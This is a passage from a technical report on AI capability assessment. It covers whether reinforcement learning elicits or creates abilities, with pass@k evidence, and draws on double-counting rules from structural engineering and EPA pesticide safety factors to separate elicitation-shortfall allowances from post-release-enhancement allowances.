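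### Accessible support

"The model sometimes succeeds" is an empty criterion without a limit on the number of attempts, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. To deal with this, Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce in practice within a finite budget. In their terms, training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours inside this set more reliable, and creates one if it enlarges the set. They distinguish four regimes:

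| Behaviour | Before training | What a gain requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Appears under ordinary sampling | Examples or preferences that make it consistent |
| Rare | Appears only over many attempts | A way to pick out the successes, so that training can strengthen them |
| Behind a barrier | Needs a series of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling can't reliably complete it | Search, rewards for intermediate steps, tools or interaction |
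| Out of reach | Has no chance of appearing | New information, a different learning process or a stronger model |

The rare behaviours are the easiest to mistake for new capabilities. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Li and Liu use a standard result for the best possible outcome of such training:

q(y) = p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, q(y) is its probability after training, and R(y) is its reward. β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z scales the probabilities so that they add to 1. For any two answers, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^(D/β), where D is the difference in their rewards.

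Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.2%, or odds of 1 to 499. The right answer earns a reward of 1, and every wrong answer earns 0. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The odds become about 44 to 1 in favour of the right answer, and the model gives it 98% of the time. With β at 0.2 the model gives it only 23% of the time, and with β at 1 only 0.5%. With β at 0.1, a tester who tried the task once before training and once after would almost certainly see a failure turn into a success, although training had only changed the odds between answers the model could already give.

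Real training can't reach that ideal unless at least one of the model's attempts is right. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in most of the studies below, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if every attempt earns 0, the average is also 0, so the group provides no signal favouring one answer over another. At a success rate of 0.2%, about one in 63 groups of eight attempts contains a success, while at one in a billion, effectively none would.

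Barriers are different because more attempts of the same kind may not help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. A model that doesn't know who directed the film has to search for the name and then search for that person. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do this, however many attempts it gets. Zhai and colleagues therefore report pass@(k,T), which measures success when an agent has k attempts of up to T rounds of interaction each.

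Li and Liu say that accessible support has no unique estimator. It depends on the original model, the sampling method, the means of evaluation and the computing budget. A behaviour with a 0.2% success rate has a 12% chance of appearing in 64 attempts and an 86% chance in 1,000, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether later training elicited it or created it. The fourth regime also depends on the budget in practice. Strictly, it requires a probability of exactly zero, which language models hardly ever assign, so "out of reach" usually means too rare to find with the available computing budget.

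### Base models that overtake trained ones

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests on the model's code. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained this way with their base models, the versions from before this training, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts.

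One of their experiments followed Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through training on difficult mathematics problems. These are its scores on 821 problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A one-point difference could easily be chance with this many problems, but the 5-point fall by step 450 probably isn't. On MATH-500, an easier set, pass@256 stayed within about a point of the base model's 96.2% throughout, and was slightly higher at step 150. Training clearly improved reliability on both sets, but the loss of range was less consistent.

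The two versions also solved mostly the same problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which might explain why the trained model covers fewer problems. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. It still fell behind the base model at large k, so the loss of variety is only part of the explanation. A model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model (distillation) beat its base model at every k they tried. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses only the model's own attempts, distillation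 adds solutions from another model.

Later studies found similar patterns. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run with Qwen3-14B that raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and got right afterward. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. It succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts on average, so most of these problems were not far beyond what it could do in one attempt. However, longer training in the same study modestly improved reasoning, in addition to having a much larger effect on the format of the answers.

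### Lucky answers

A base model may get the right answer for the wrong reasons, and drawing more samples makes this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer to any given problem. A high pass@1,024 on this test therefore does not by itself show mathematical ability.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using another language model to check the reasoning several times. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to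 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

This objection weakens the evidence from AIME more than the other evidence. Wen and colleagues found a smaller effect on MATH-500 and another competition set, and none on a set that included many physics problems. Yue and colleagues had also read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024 after they removed problems that were easy to guess. The evidence from programming is mixed. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover there, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, but Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead.

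A safety assessor may not always want the stricter measure. If a model gives a confused explanation but then writes a working attack on a computer system, ordinary pass@k is the right measure. Sound reasoning matters more when people have to apply the answer to a new situation or can't test it before they use it.

### Longer training, tools and teachers

As Wen and colleagues describe it, ProRL (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, suggests that the narrowing Yue and colleagues observed might come from training too briefly on one kind of problem. ProRL reported new reasoning patterns after longer training, but also some loss in pass@k. More steps alone don't seem to be enough, since pass@256 in the Qwen2.5-7B experiment was still falling after 450 steps. That experiment used only mathematics problems, though, so it doesn't test whether more varied problems would help.

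Zhai and colleagues looked for new abilities in agents instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a small collection of documents, and counted how many questions it could solve at least once in 64 attempts of up to five rounds each. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the first, the total rose from 77 before training to 81 after, as the model solved five new questions and no longer solved one. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach agents new capabilities.

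Six changed questions are too few to support that conclusion. Of 100 mathematics problems that the training didn't cover, three became solvable and three stopped being solvable, so six can change without any overall gain. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time has only a 47% chance of counting as solvable in 64 attempts. When Zhai and colleagues analysed the mechanism, they found that training shifted the agent towards the more successful of the strategies it already used, which also fits elicitation. Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning is stronger evidence that the training method matters. After fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems, the agent could no longer solve seven of the two-step questions and had gained only three.

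A method that gave the model outside help produced larger gains. Cai and colleagues gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find out what it could solve. They chose ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it narrowly failed to solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to these, and then applied reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times. Across five models, the method raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

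The teacher supplied something the models had not found in 256 attempts. Because this took very few examples, a measure in bits such as EDL might class the resulting ability as latent, even though repeated sampling had indicated that the models lacked it.

The evidence favours the view that short reinforcement learning on one kind of problem elicits abilities the model already has, but the effect of longer or more varied training remains open. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate "fundamental and unresolved". Wen and colleagues note that most of the studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive. A leading developer's much larger training runs may not be equally limited.

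### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Rewards unrelated to the right answers can't teach a model those answers, even if its scores improve. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports a significant improvement from training on a single problem. Both results suggest that the model already had most of the ability it needed.

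The effect of random rewards is much less general than the headline figure suggests. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. That review describes three competing explanations:

- GRPO limits how far one update can change the model, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours habits that are already strong, such as reasoning in the form of computer code.
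- Qwen may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%.
- A third group thinks that the bias from GRPO's limit is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit more, including some outside the Qwen family.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used newly generated arithmetic problems to avoid leaked questions. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards, but its training was unstable with random ones. With correct rewards it also surpassed its own best-of-16 level, though 16 attempts are too few to show that the ability was new. A memorised answer is latent in that the weights contain it, but it isn't evidence of how the model would do on problems it hasn't seen.

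Much of the 21.4-point gain may have been an elicitation shortfall in the "before" score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat improvements that need no training, such as putting worked examples in the prompt. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* puts the disputed starting score at 49.4%, compared with 64.3% in the critics' evaluation. If the higher figure is right, random rewards added only 6.5 points. The original team later reported, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that a meaningless prompt improved the untrained model by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. An assessor who recorded the prompt gain as shortfall and the full training gain as enhancement would probably count most of the improvement twice.

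Random rewards may still be useful as a test for latent capability. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two OLMo-2 checkpoints of the same size and design were trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards, and one gained more on average than the other. Luck in which answers were rewarded can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both. As with adding noise to the weights, an improvement would be evidence of latent capability, but the lack of one would show little, because replications of the Qwen result often disagree.

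### Attempts and checking in the reference state

The dispute affects the allowances because the same training can have opposite effects at different values of k. After 450 steps, reinforcement learning had added 18 points to Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on the 821 held-out problems and taken 5 points off its pass@256. An assessor who mixes the two measures can make either error:

- Suppose the testers allow 256 attempts to remove any elicitation shortfall and report 69.1%. If they then add the 18-point gain as an enhancement allowance, the total is 87%. With 256 attempts, the trained model actually scored 63.9%.
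- Suppose instead that they allow one attempt and report 10.2%. If they add nothing for reinforcement learning because they have read that it creates no new capabilities, they miss a rise to 28.3%.

A base model's pass@k isn't a good forecast of its pass@1 after training. The base model here scored 69.1% with 256 attempts, about 41 points higher than the trained model scored with one. If training only elicits existing abilities, the base model's pass@k is a rough ceiling on the trained model's pass@1, but in this case the ceiling was very loose.

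Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues measured the importance of this with Codex-S, a version of Codex that they had trained further on working functions:

| How one answer is chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 37.7% |
| The one of 100 attempts to which the model gives the highest average probability per token | 44.5% |
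| Any of 100 attempts that passes the tests | 77.5% |

Without the tests, 100 attempts added about 7 points instead of 40. Someone who wants a recipe for a dangerous chemical may have to follow it to learn whether it works. At a success rate of 0.2%, 1,000 attempts would produce about two correct recipes and 998 wrong ones. Even when checking is easy, as it often is in an attack on a computer, the first few failures may alert the victim or the company that runs the model.

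Reinforcement learning can make a practical difference to people who can't check answers, even when it creates no capability in Li and Liu's sense. Only the trainers need a way to recognise correct answers. If training raises the chance of a right answer from 0.2% to 98%, users can take the first answer.

Both allowances therefore need the same reference state, meaning the checkpoint, methods, budget, actor and date against which the assessor defines them. It has to include the number of attempts, the number of rounds in each attempt, the sampling temperature, and how the actor picks out a success. How large the budget should be is a separate choice, but these details affect how an ability is counted. Suppose a model succeeds at a programming task 0.2% of the time. If the reference state allows 1,000 attempts, with tests to choose between them, that success rate is already part of the best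 reachable score. If it allows one attempt, with no means of checking, the success rate contributes almost nothing, and if someone later makes the model reliable through reinforcement learning that the stated methods did not include, the gain is a post-release enhancement.

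## How structural design and toxicology avoid counting an uncertainty twice

Structural engineers and toxicologists also apply several safety adjustments to one measured number, each for a different reason. Engineers start from the strength of a material, and toxicologists start from a dose tested on animals. Both fields have written rules for keeping the reasons separate.

### Loads and materials in the Eurocode

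EN 1990 is the European standard that gives the general rules for designing buildings and bridges. Engineers multiply each expected load by a partial factor, divide each material strength by another, and check that the structure can still carry the load. The 2002 edition builds each partial factor from two parts:

γF = γf × γSd (loads)

γM = γm × γRd (materials)

- γf covers the chance that a load is worse than the value the engineer assumed.
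- γSd covers error in the model, mainly in the calculation that turns loads into forces inside the structure.
- γm covers the chance that the material is weaker than assumed.
- γRd covers error in the formula that turns the strength of the material into the strength of a beam or column. It also covers errors in the dimensions, unless the engineer models those separately.

The standard recommends an overall factor of 1.5 for variable loads, such as people and furniture. It gives a range of 1.05 to 1.15 for γSd in most common cases. Countries may choose their own values for some factors, as the British edition explains (BSI, 2002). The second generation of the standard still relies mainly on partial factors, according to UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990*.

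If γSd is 1.10, γf has to be about 1.36 for their product to be 1.5. Suppose researchers get 1.36 by weighing the people and furniture on many floors, so that their data contain only the variation in the load. If they instead measured the forces in the floor beams and compared them with the forces a designer would have calculated, they might have better evidence, but the differences would come from the calculation as well as the load. Suppose this method gives 1.50. Multiplying that by γSd would count the error in the calculation twice.

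| What the researchers measured | γf | γSd | Design load for an expected 100 kN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads only | 1.36 | 1.10 | 150 kN |
| Forces in the beams, with γSd still applied | 1.50 | 1.10 | 165 kN |
| Loads only, with γSd left out by mistake | 1.36 | none | 136 kN |

In the second row, the beam is 10% stronger than necessary. The third row has a gap, which leaves the beam about 9% weaker than intended. The formula is correct in every row, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking how the researchers got γf.

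Engineers can make the same mistake with materials. Designers of a new building know the strength of concrete from test specimens, but the concrete in the finished structure differs somewhat. Suppose the specimens vary by 10% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) and the ratio between specimen and structure varies by 12%. If the two are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is √(10² + 12²), or about 16%. For an existing building, an engineer can test samples drilled from the structure itself. Those samples vary by about 16%, which already includes the 12%. An engineer who adds the 12% again gets about 20%.

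An annex to EN 1990 can be used to calculate how much the inflated variation lowers the design strength. If strengths follow a lognormal distribution and the building has the usual safety target, the design strength is the mean multiplied by e^(−3.04V), where V is the total variation. Leaving other sources of error aside, the design strength is 62% of the mean with the correct variation and 55% with the inflated one. That difference could be enough to make engineers condemn a sound building.

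A change in the starting value can also cause double counting. As Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Eurocodes reliability basics* explains, older codes used a single safety coefficient to cover everything the designer didn't know, including the ordinary scatter in the material. Newer codes start from a characteristic value, which for a material is usually the strength that 95% of samples exceed, so it already allows for some of the scatter. For a concrete with a mean strength of 38 megapascals (MPa) and a characteristic strength of 30 MPa, a hypothetical old coefficient of 1.9 applied to the mean gives a design strength of 20 MPa, and so does a modern factor of 1.5 applied to the characteristic value. Applying the old coefficient to the characteristic value would count some of the scatter twice and give 15.8 MPa.

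People who calibrate load factors have to deal with this kind of hidden caution. One report on calibration, listed by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, takes account of the "additional safeties" that designers generally introduce for climatic loads. If an estimate of the snow on a roof is already on the high side, a load factor calibrated as if the estimate were unbiased will add the same caution again.

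### The children's factor for pesticides

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much of a pesticide may remain on food. Its toxicologists usually start from the highest dose that caused no observed harm in an animal study. They divide this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The result is the reference dose, which the EPA treats as safe. If an important study is missing or inadequate, they also divide by a database uncertainty factor. In 1999 the EPA proposed a database factor of 3 for one missing key study and 10 for more than one.

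The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 (FQPA) added a tenfold safety margin for infants and children, to account for possible harm before and after birth and for how complete the data on toxicity and exposure were. The Environmental Protection Agency may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for children. Since the agency already had a factor for missing toxicity data, the same missing study could now justify both factors.

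EPA's draft policy *The Office of Pesticide Programs' Policy on Determination of the Appropriate FQPA* (1999) discusses this risk in a section called "The Problem of Double-Counting". The agency defined the children's margin as additional only to the two standard tenfold factors, so the database factor counts as part of that margin and one missing study can't justify two factors. The policy also warns that the same concern could come up at several stages, because assessors consider children when they study the hazard, estimate exposure, and combine the two. Its remedy is for assessors to record what they decided at each stage and why, so that the last stage deals only with the concerns that remain.

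EPA received about 825 comments on its proposals. In its reply, *Office of Pesticide Programs' Policy on The Determination of The Appropriate FQPA* (2002), it repeated the warning about double counting and added that staff who are confused about which stage should deal with missing data might apply no factor for it at all. The final guidance kept the link between the two factors. On its website, EPA says the guidance explains how the factors for data deficiencies will address the Act's concern about completeness.

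EPA gives a simple example in which the tested dose is 10 and the combined factor is 100, so the reference dose is 0.1. To see what double counting would do, suppose that one key study on young animals is missing and that the database factor is 3:

| Treatment of the missing study | Combined factor | Safe dose |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 100 | 0.1 |
| Database factor of 3, which reliable data show is enough for children | 300 | 0.033 |
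| Default children's factor of 10, with the database factor inside it | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Database factor of 3, then a separate children's factor of 10 | 3,000 | 0.0033 |

The fourth row counts the missing study twice. If children's actual exposure were 0.005, the pesticide would pass under the third row but fail under the fourth. The first row doesn't account for the missing study at all, and would allow ten times as much exposure as the third.

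The agency's example also shows how mixing two methods of calculation could apply the same factor twice. Toxicologists can compare exposure with the reference dose, or they can divide the tested dose by the exposure and check that the resulting margin is large enough. The two methods agree: an exposure of 0.05 is half the pesticide's reference dose of 0.1, and the margin is 10/0.05, or 200, which is twice the required 100. But the reference dose already includes the factor of 100. Someone who divided it by the exposure would get 2, and if they still required a margin of 100, they would reject a pesticide with twice the necessary protection. EPA knew of no case in which its pesticide office had combined the methods in this way.

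Toxicologists sometimes split a factor when new data cover half of it. The tenfold factor for differences between animals and people allows for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical (toxicokinetics) and how strongly the tissues react to it (toxicodynamics). In a review of how it sets reference doses, EPA considered adjusting oral doses for body size, which would divide a rat dose by about 4. Because this adjustment covers only toxicokinetics, a factor of 3 (the square root of 10, rounded) would remain for toxicodynamics. A rat dose of 12 would then become 1 before the allowance for differences between people. Keeping the full factor of 10 would count toxicokinetics twice and give 0.3.

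This review also recommended limiting the combined uncertainty factor in a reference dose to 3,000, and avoiding reference doses that need the full factor of 10 in four or more areas. One reason was that the factors probably overlap. Multiplying cautious factors exaggerates the total even when they don't overlap. Suppose four independent errors each have a typical value of 1 and only a 5% chance of exceeding 10. Their product has a 5% chance of exceeding about 100, but multiplying four factors of 10 gives 10,000. A ceiling helps with this problem, but it is a poor test for double counting, since the total in the last row of the table is exactly 3,000 and therefore within the limit.

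EPA says that the final children's factor could also be larger than ten. It dropped the phrase "retain, reduce or remove" from its policy because those words implied that ten was the maximum.

Some of the agency's critics thought it was using the overlap to justify protecting children less. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that Congress wanted more than the traditional factors, and that treating the new margin as a variation on them gave the agency excuses not to keep it. The agency replied that the Act mentions the completeness of toxicity data, which is what the database factor was for. This answer is convincing for the database factor, but the critics had identified a real danger, because anyone who wants a smaller allowance can claim that another one already covers the same concern. The requirement for reliable data puts the burden of proof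 on whoever wants to depart from the default.

Arguments have continued despite that requirement. In *Dichlorvos (DDVP); Order Denying NRDC's Objections on Remand*, EPA rejected NRDC's objection that the agency had unlawfully reduced the tenfold factor for dichlorvos, an insecticide.

### What the two fields have in common

Engineers and toxicologists name each source of error and give it one factor. They also have to check which sources of error the data behind each factor already include. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, likewise warns scientists not to "double-count" an effect by adding a separate allowance for it when it already contributed to the scatter in their readings.

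Checking for double counting is easier in engineering, where researchers can often measure one source of error at a time. Toxicologists depend more on definitions and written records, since a factor of 10 is a convention, not an estimate for the particular chemical. EPA declined to use a formula to split the children's factor between possible harm and missing data. Assessors can therefore assign a concern to one factor without knowing exactly how much of that factor it accounts for.

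This works only if the definitions are very clear. The American Water Works Association supported the agency's general approach but complained that the draft left it unclear whether the database factor was part of the children's factor or separate from it, although the draft answered that question in more than one place. If an interested expert reader could miss the answer, a reader who sees only the final number has little chance of working out what it covers.

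### Where the comparison fails

A beam's strength may be uncertain when the engineer signs the drawings, and rust may reduce it later, but new research on beams can only change what people know about that strength. An AI model's best reachable score, however, can rise after release because somebody invents a new method, even if the weights stay the same.

Toxicology comes a little closer, because its standard for complete data changes over time. In 1999 EPA counted five studies as the core of a good toxicity database, and it planned to raise the number to six and later to eight. A pesticide's data could therefore be complete one year and incomplete a few years later. NRDC argued that the planned additions made every existing database incomplete, so every pesticide should get the extra factor of 10. EPA preferred to look at what the existing data showed about each pesticide. Still, a new kind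 of study only reveals harm that the pesticide could already do.

An elicitation shortfall is like a missing study in toxicology, because more work today can reduce it. Post-release enhancement has no good equivalent in toxicology or structural design. In its review of reference doses, EPA distinguishes uncertainty, which better data can often reduce, from variability, which refers to real differences such as those between people. Methods developed after release fit neither category well, because they change the quantity the assessor is trying to measure.

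They are also much harder to calibrate. Engineers can weigh the contents of hundreds of floors and expect the next to be roughly similar, but an AI assessor can't sample methods that nobody has invented. Past methods are a poor guide to new ones because the gain from a single method can differ enormously between benchmarks, as it did in Davidson and colleagues' estimates for Minerva.

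## Rules for separating the two allowances

Engineers and toxicologists avoid double counting by writing down what each factor covers and checking what their data already include. An AI assessor can similarly set the boundary between the two allowances at the best score reachable on the day of the assessment. The shortfall allowance ends at that score, where the enhancement allowance begins.

### A middle score that cancels out

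F(w, M, B) is the best score that a chosen actor can reach with weights w, methods M and budget B. The weights are those of the checkpoint the assessor tested. M includes fine-tuning if the actor can do it, so a fine-tuned copy's score counts towards F as long as the fine-tuning started from w. B covers tokens, attempts, money and working time.

This notation isn't standard. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026), a theory paper, takes a related approach and describes a model by a family of capabilities, one for each level of available resources. Under that description, one system can be better than another in principle and still do worse at a finite budget, so two values of F are comparable only if their budgets are known.

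Let M₀ and B₀ be the actor's methods and budget at the assessment date, and M₁ and B₁ the same things at the end of the period that the assessment covers. If the measured score is m, then:

Shortfall = F(w, M₀, B₀) − m

Enhancement = F(w, M₁, B₁) − F(w, M₀, B₀)

Shortfall + enhancement = F(w, M₁, B₁) − m

The middle score, F(w, M₀, B₀), cancels because the first line adds it and the second subtracts it. Adding both allowances to m therefore gives exactly the best score at the end of the period, with no gain counted twice or left out.

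Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 in its pre-release test. With known methods and the stated budget, the testers could have reached 48. A year later, the best score anyone can get from the same weights is 55. The shortfall is 8, the enhancement is 7, and 40 + 8 + 7 = 55.

The cancellation fails if the two allowances use different middle scores. Say the shortfall allowance ends at a score of a, while the enhancement allowance starts from a score of b. Then:

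Projected score = F(w, M₁, B₁) + (a − b)

If a is higher than b, the assessor counts the stretch between them twice. If a is lower, the assessor leaves that stretch out.

An assessor with an accurate forecast of the full 15-point rise, perhaps from a very similar older model, could still count it twice. Suppose one colleague attributes the whole rise to weak testing and enters 15 as shortfall, so a is 55. Another attributes it to new methods and enters 15 as enhancement, so b is 40. The projected score is then 70, which is 15 points too high.

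A gap can arise in the same organisation. The testers allow only for the faults they noticed, which are worth 3 points, so a is 43. The forecasters consider only newly invented methods, which add 7 points to what all known methods can achieve, so b is 48. The projected score is 50, which leaves out the 5 points from known methods that nobody tried.

Whether these errors matter depends on the threshold at which the model needs stronger safeguards:

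| Allowances | Projected score | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared middle score (8 + 7) | 55 | Below | Above |
| Double counting (15 + 15) | 70 | Above, so the developer adds safeguards it doesn't need | Above |
| Gap (3 + 7) | 50 | Below | Below, so the developer leaves out safeguards it needs |

Each error changes one decision and leaves the other alone, so a correct decision is weak evidence that the allowances were right.

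The formula also requires one kind of arithmetic throughout. Time horizons are often easier to compare as multiples. If a model's measured horizon is 4 hours, the testers could have reached 6, and the best result a year later is 12, the allowances are factors of 1.5 and 2. Multiplying 4 by both gives 12. An assessor who describes the same gains as 50% and 100%, adds them, and increases the measured horizon by 150% gets 10 hours, which is 2 hours too low even though both allowances are correct.

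Enhancement is never negative while the old methods remain available, because the actor can go back to them. It can be negative for an outsider who loses access to those methods, for example when a developer closes its fine-tuning service.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

The formula works for any choice of M₀ and B₀, so it doesn't determine which gains belong before the middle score. Four possible rules could decide this, based on the weights, the date, the amount of information, or the actor's means.

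To compare them, suppose the 15-point rise has the following parts. For simplicity, this example assumes that each gain is the same size regardless of the order in which the gains are added. Real gains may interact, and a four-cell re-test can show whether they do.

| Source of the gain | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the testers noticed | 3 | 43 |
| A published scaffold that nobody tried | 3 | 46 |
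| Longer runs, within the stated budget | 2 | 48 |
| A prompt that somebody invents after the assessment | 2 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning by outsiders on newly collected data | 3 | 53 |
| A tool that somebody releases after the assessment | 2 | 55 |

The developer also updates the model's weights during the year, which would add another 6 points and bring the score to 61. The next table shows how each rule handles everything except the faults that the testers noticed:

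| Case | Frozen weights | Date of the method | Information added | Actor and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known scaffold nobody tried | Shortfall | Shortfall | Unclear unless the assessor decides whether its code counts | Shortfall if the actor could run it |
| New prompt | Shortfall; double-counted if the forecast includes prompts | Enhancement | Shortfall; double-counted if the forecast includes prompts | Cannot be applied, because the prompt is free to use but hard to find |
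| Longer runs | Shortfall at any price | Gap if they were too expensive on the day | Shortfall at any price | Shortfall up to the budget, enhancement beyond it |
| Outside fine-tuning on new data | Enhancement | Double-counted if one person dates the technique and another the data | Cannot be applied without a cutoff in bits | Unclear whether the actor could have collected the data |
| New tool | Shortfall; double-counted if the forecast includes tools | Enhancement | Unclear unless the assessor decides whether its code counts | Cannot be applied, because it may be cheap to build but hard to think of |
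| Developer's update | Enhancement; double-counted if the update has its own assessment | Enhancement; same risk | Cannot be applied by outsiders, who lack the training data | Enhancement; same risk |

Under the **frozen-weights rule**, a gain is shortfall if the weights stay the same and enhancement if they change. Its big advantage is that anyone with both sets of weights can check whether they are identical. In the example, the shortfall would be 12 points and the enhancement 3 points, all from the outside fine-tuning. The total is still 15, so the rule avoids double counting if people use it for both allowances.

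Someone forecasting later gains is likely to consult a survey such as that of Davidson and colleagues, which includes prompts and tools, and would enter 7 points for the new prompt, the new tool and the outside fine-tuning. The projected score would then be 40 + 12 + 7 = 59, with 4 points counted twice. Testers also can't estimate their allowance under the rule, because 4 of its 12 points depend on methods that don't exist yet.

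A frozen-weights rule can also leave a gap. Suppose the faults the testers noticed were refusals that a little fine-tuning would remove. The fix changes the weights, so it isn't shortfall under this rule, and a forecast of future inventions wouldn't include it either.

"The same weights" also has to mean one checkpoint. In the glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice*, one model can have many versions, including some fine-tuned for different purposes, and "model" normally refers to all the versions that contribute to the risk. An assessor following that usage could treat the developer's update as the same model with a higher score. Entering the update's 6 points as enhancement gives 61, above the threshold of 60. If the update also has its own assessment, those points are counted in both.

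The allowances can be separated by the date of the method, so that a gain counts as elicitation shortfall if its method existed when the model was released and as post-release enhancement if the method came later. Most people probably have this rule in mind when they separate an oversight from a discovery. It works well for published scaffolds, new prompts and new tools, but badly for longer runs. Longer runs need no new idea, so gains from a fall in prices can end up in neither allowance.

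The ingredients of outside fine-tuning can become available at different times. Here, the technique was public before the assessment, but the data were not. If the testers go by the technique's date and the forecasters go by the data's, the testers will count the 3-point gain as elicitation shortfall and the forecasters will count it again as enhancement, raising the projected score to 58. Dating a combination by the last ingredient to become available prevents this, and classifies the gain as enhancement.

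**Information added.** A rule based on EDL or task complexity counts a gain as elicitation shortfall if the method that produced it supplied few bits of information, and as post-release enhancement if it supplied many. The rule runs into the problems in the table because it has no agreed cutoff in bits and doesn't account for when a method became available.

**Actor and budget.** *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines capability elicitation as finding the score accessible with as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. This rule sets how much testing is enough and handles longer runs better than the other rules, but it needs a specific actor. The security part of the European Code defines "non-state external threats" as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to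 €1 million on one operation. That definition is for people trying to break in and steal a model, but an assessor could define a misuser of the model in the same way. At around $10 for a run of 50 million tokens, the average in AISI's cyber tests, €1 million would pay for about 100,000 runs, so long runs would clearly belong in that actor's shortfall.

The weakness is that using a method and discovering it take very different amounts of effort. Ten professionals can type a new prompt immediately and could perhaps build a new tool in a month, but only if they know what to type or build. Testers who consider only the effort of using a method will put both gains in the shortfall. Forecasters who look at when the ideas appeared will put the same gains in the enhancement allowance, so the assessor will count 4 points twice.

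Specifying the attacker also does not settle how hard to test. The Google DeepMind paper acknowledges that there is "no clear boundary", because there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. Evaluators could test harder than any attacker would, but the paper considers this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. Redwood Research is more confident about weak attackers. It suggests that a red team of 100 full-time contractors would outnumber the likely combined pool of lone terrorists and have more skill per person.

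### A combined rule

A workable boundary fixes the checkpoint and combines the date with the actor and budget:

- A gain is shortfall if the stated actor could have achieved it by the cutoff date, from the tested checkpoint and within the stated budget. The methods must have been public by then or known to the testers.
- A gain is enhancement if it becomes possible for that actor, from the same checkpoint, only after the cutoff and before the end of the covered period.
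- A gain belongs in neither allowance if it needs new weights from the developer and those weights have their own assessment.

This puts the noticed faults, the known scaffold and the affordable longer runs in the shortfall, which totals 8 points. The new prompt, the new tool and the outside fine-tuning make up the 7 points of enhancement. The developer's 6 points count toward neither allowance unless the developer plans to update the model without a new assessment. In that case, they must be added to the enhancement allowance, raising it to 13 points.

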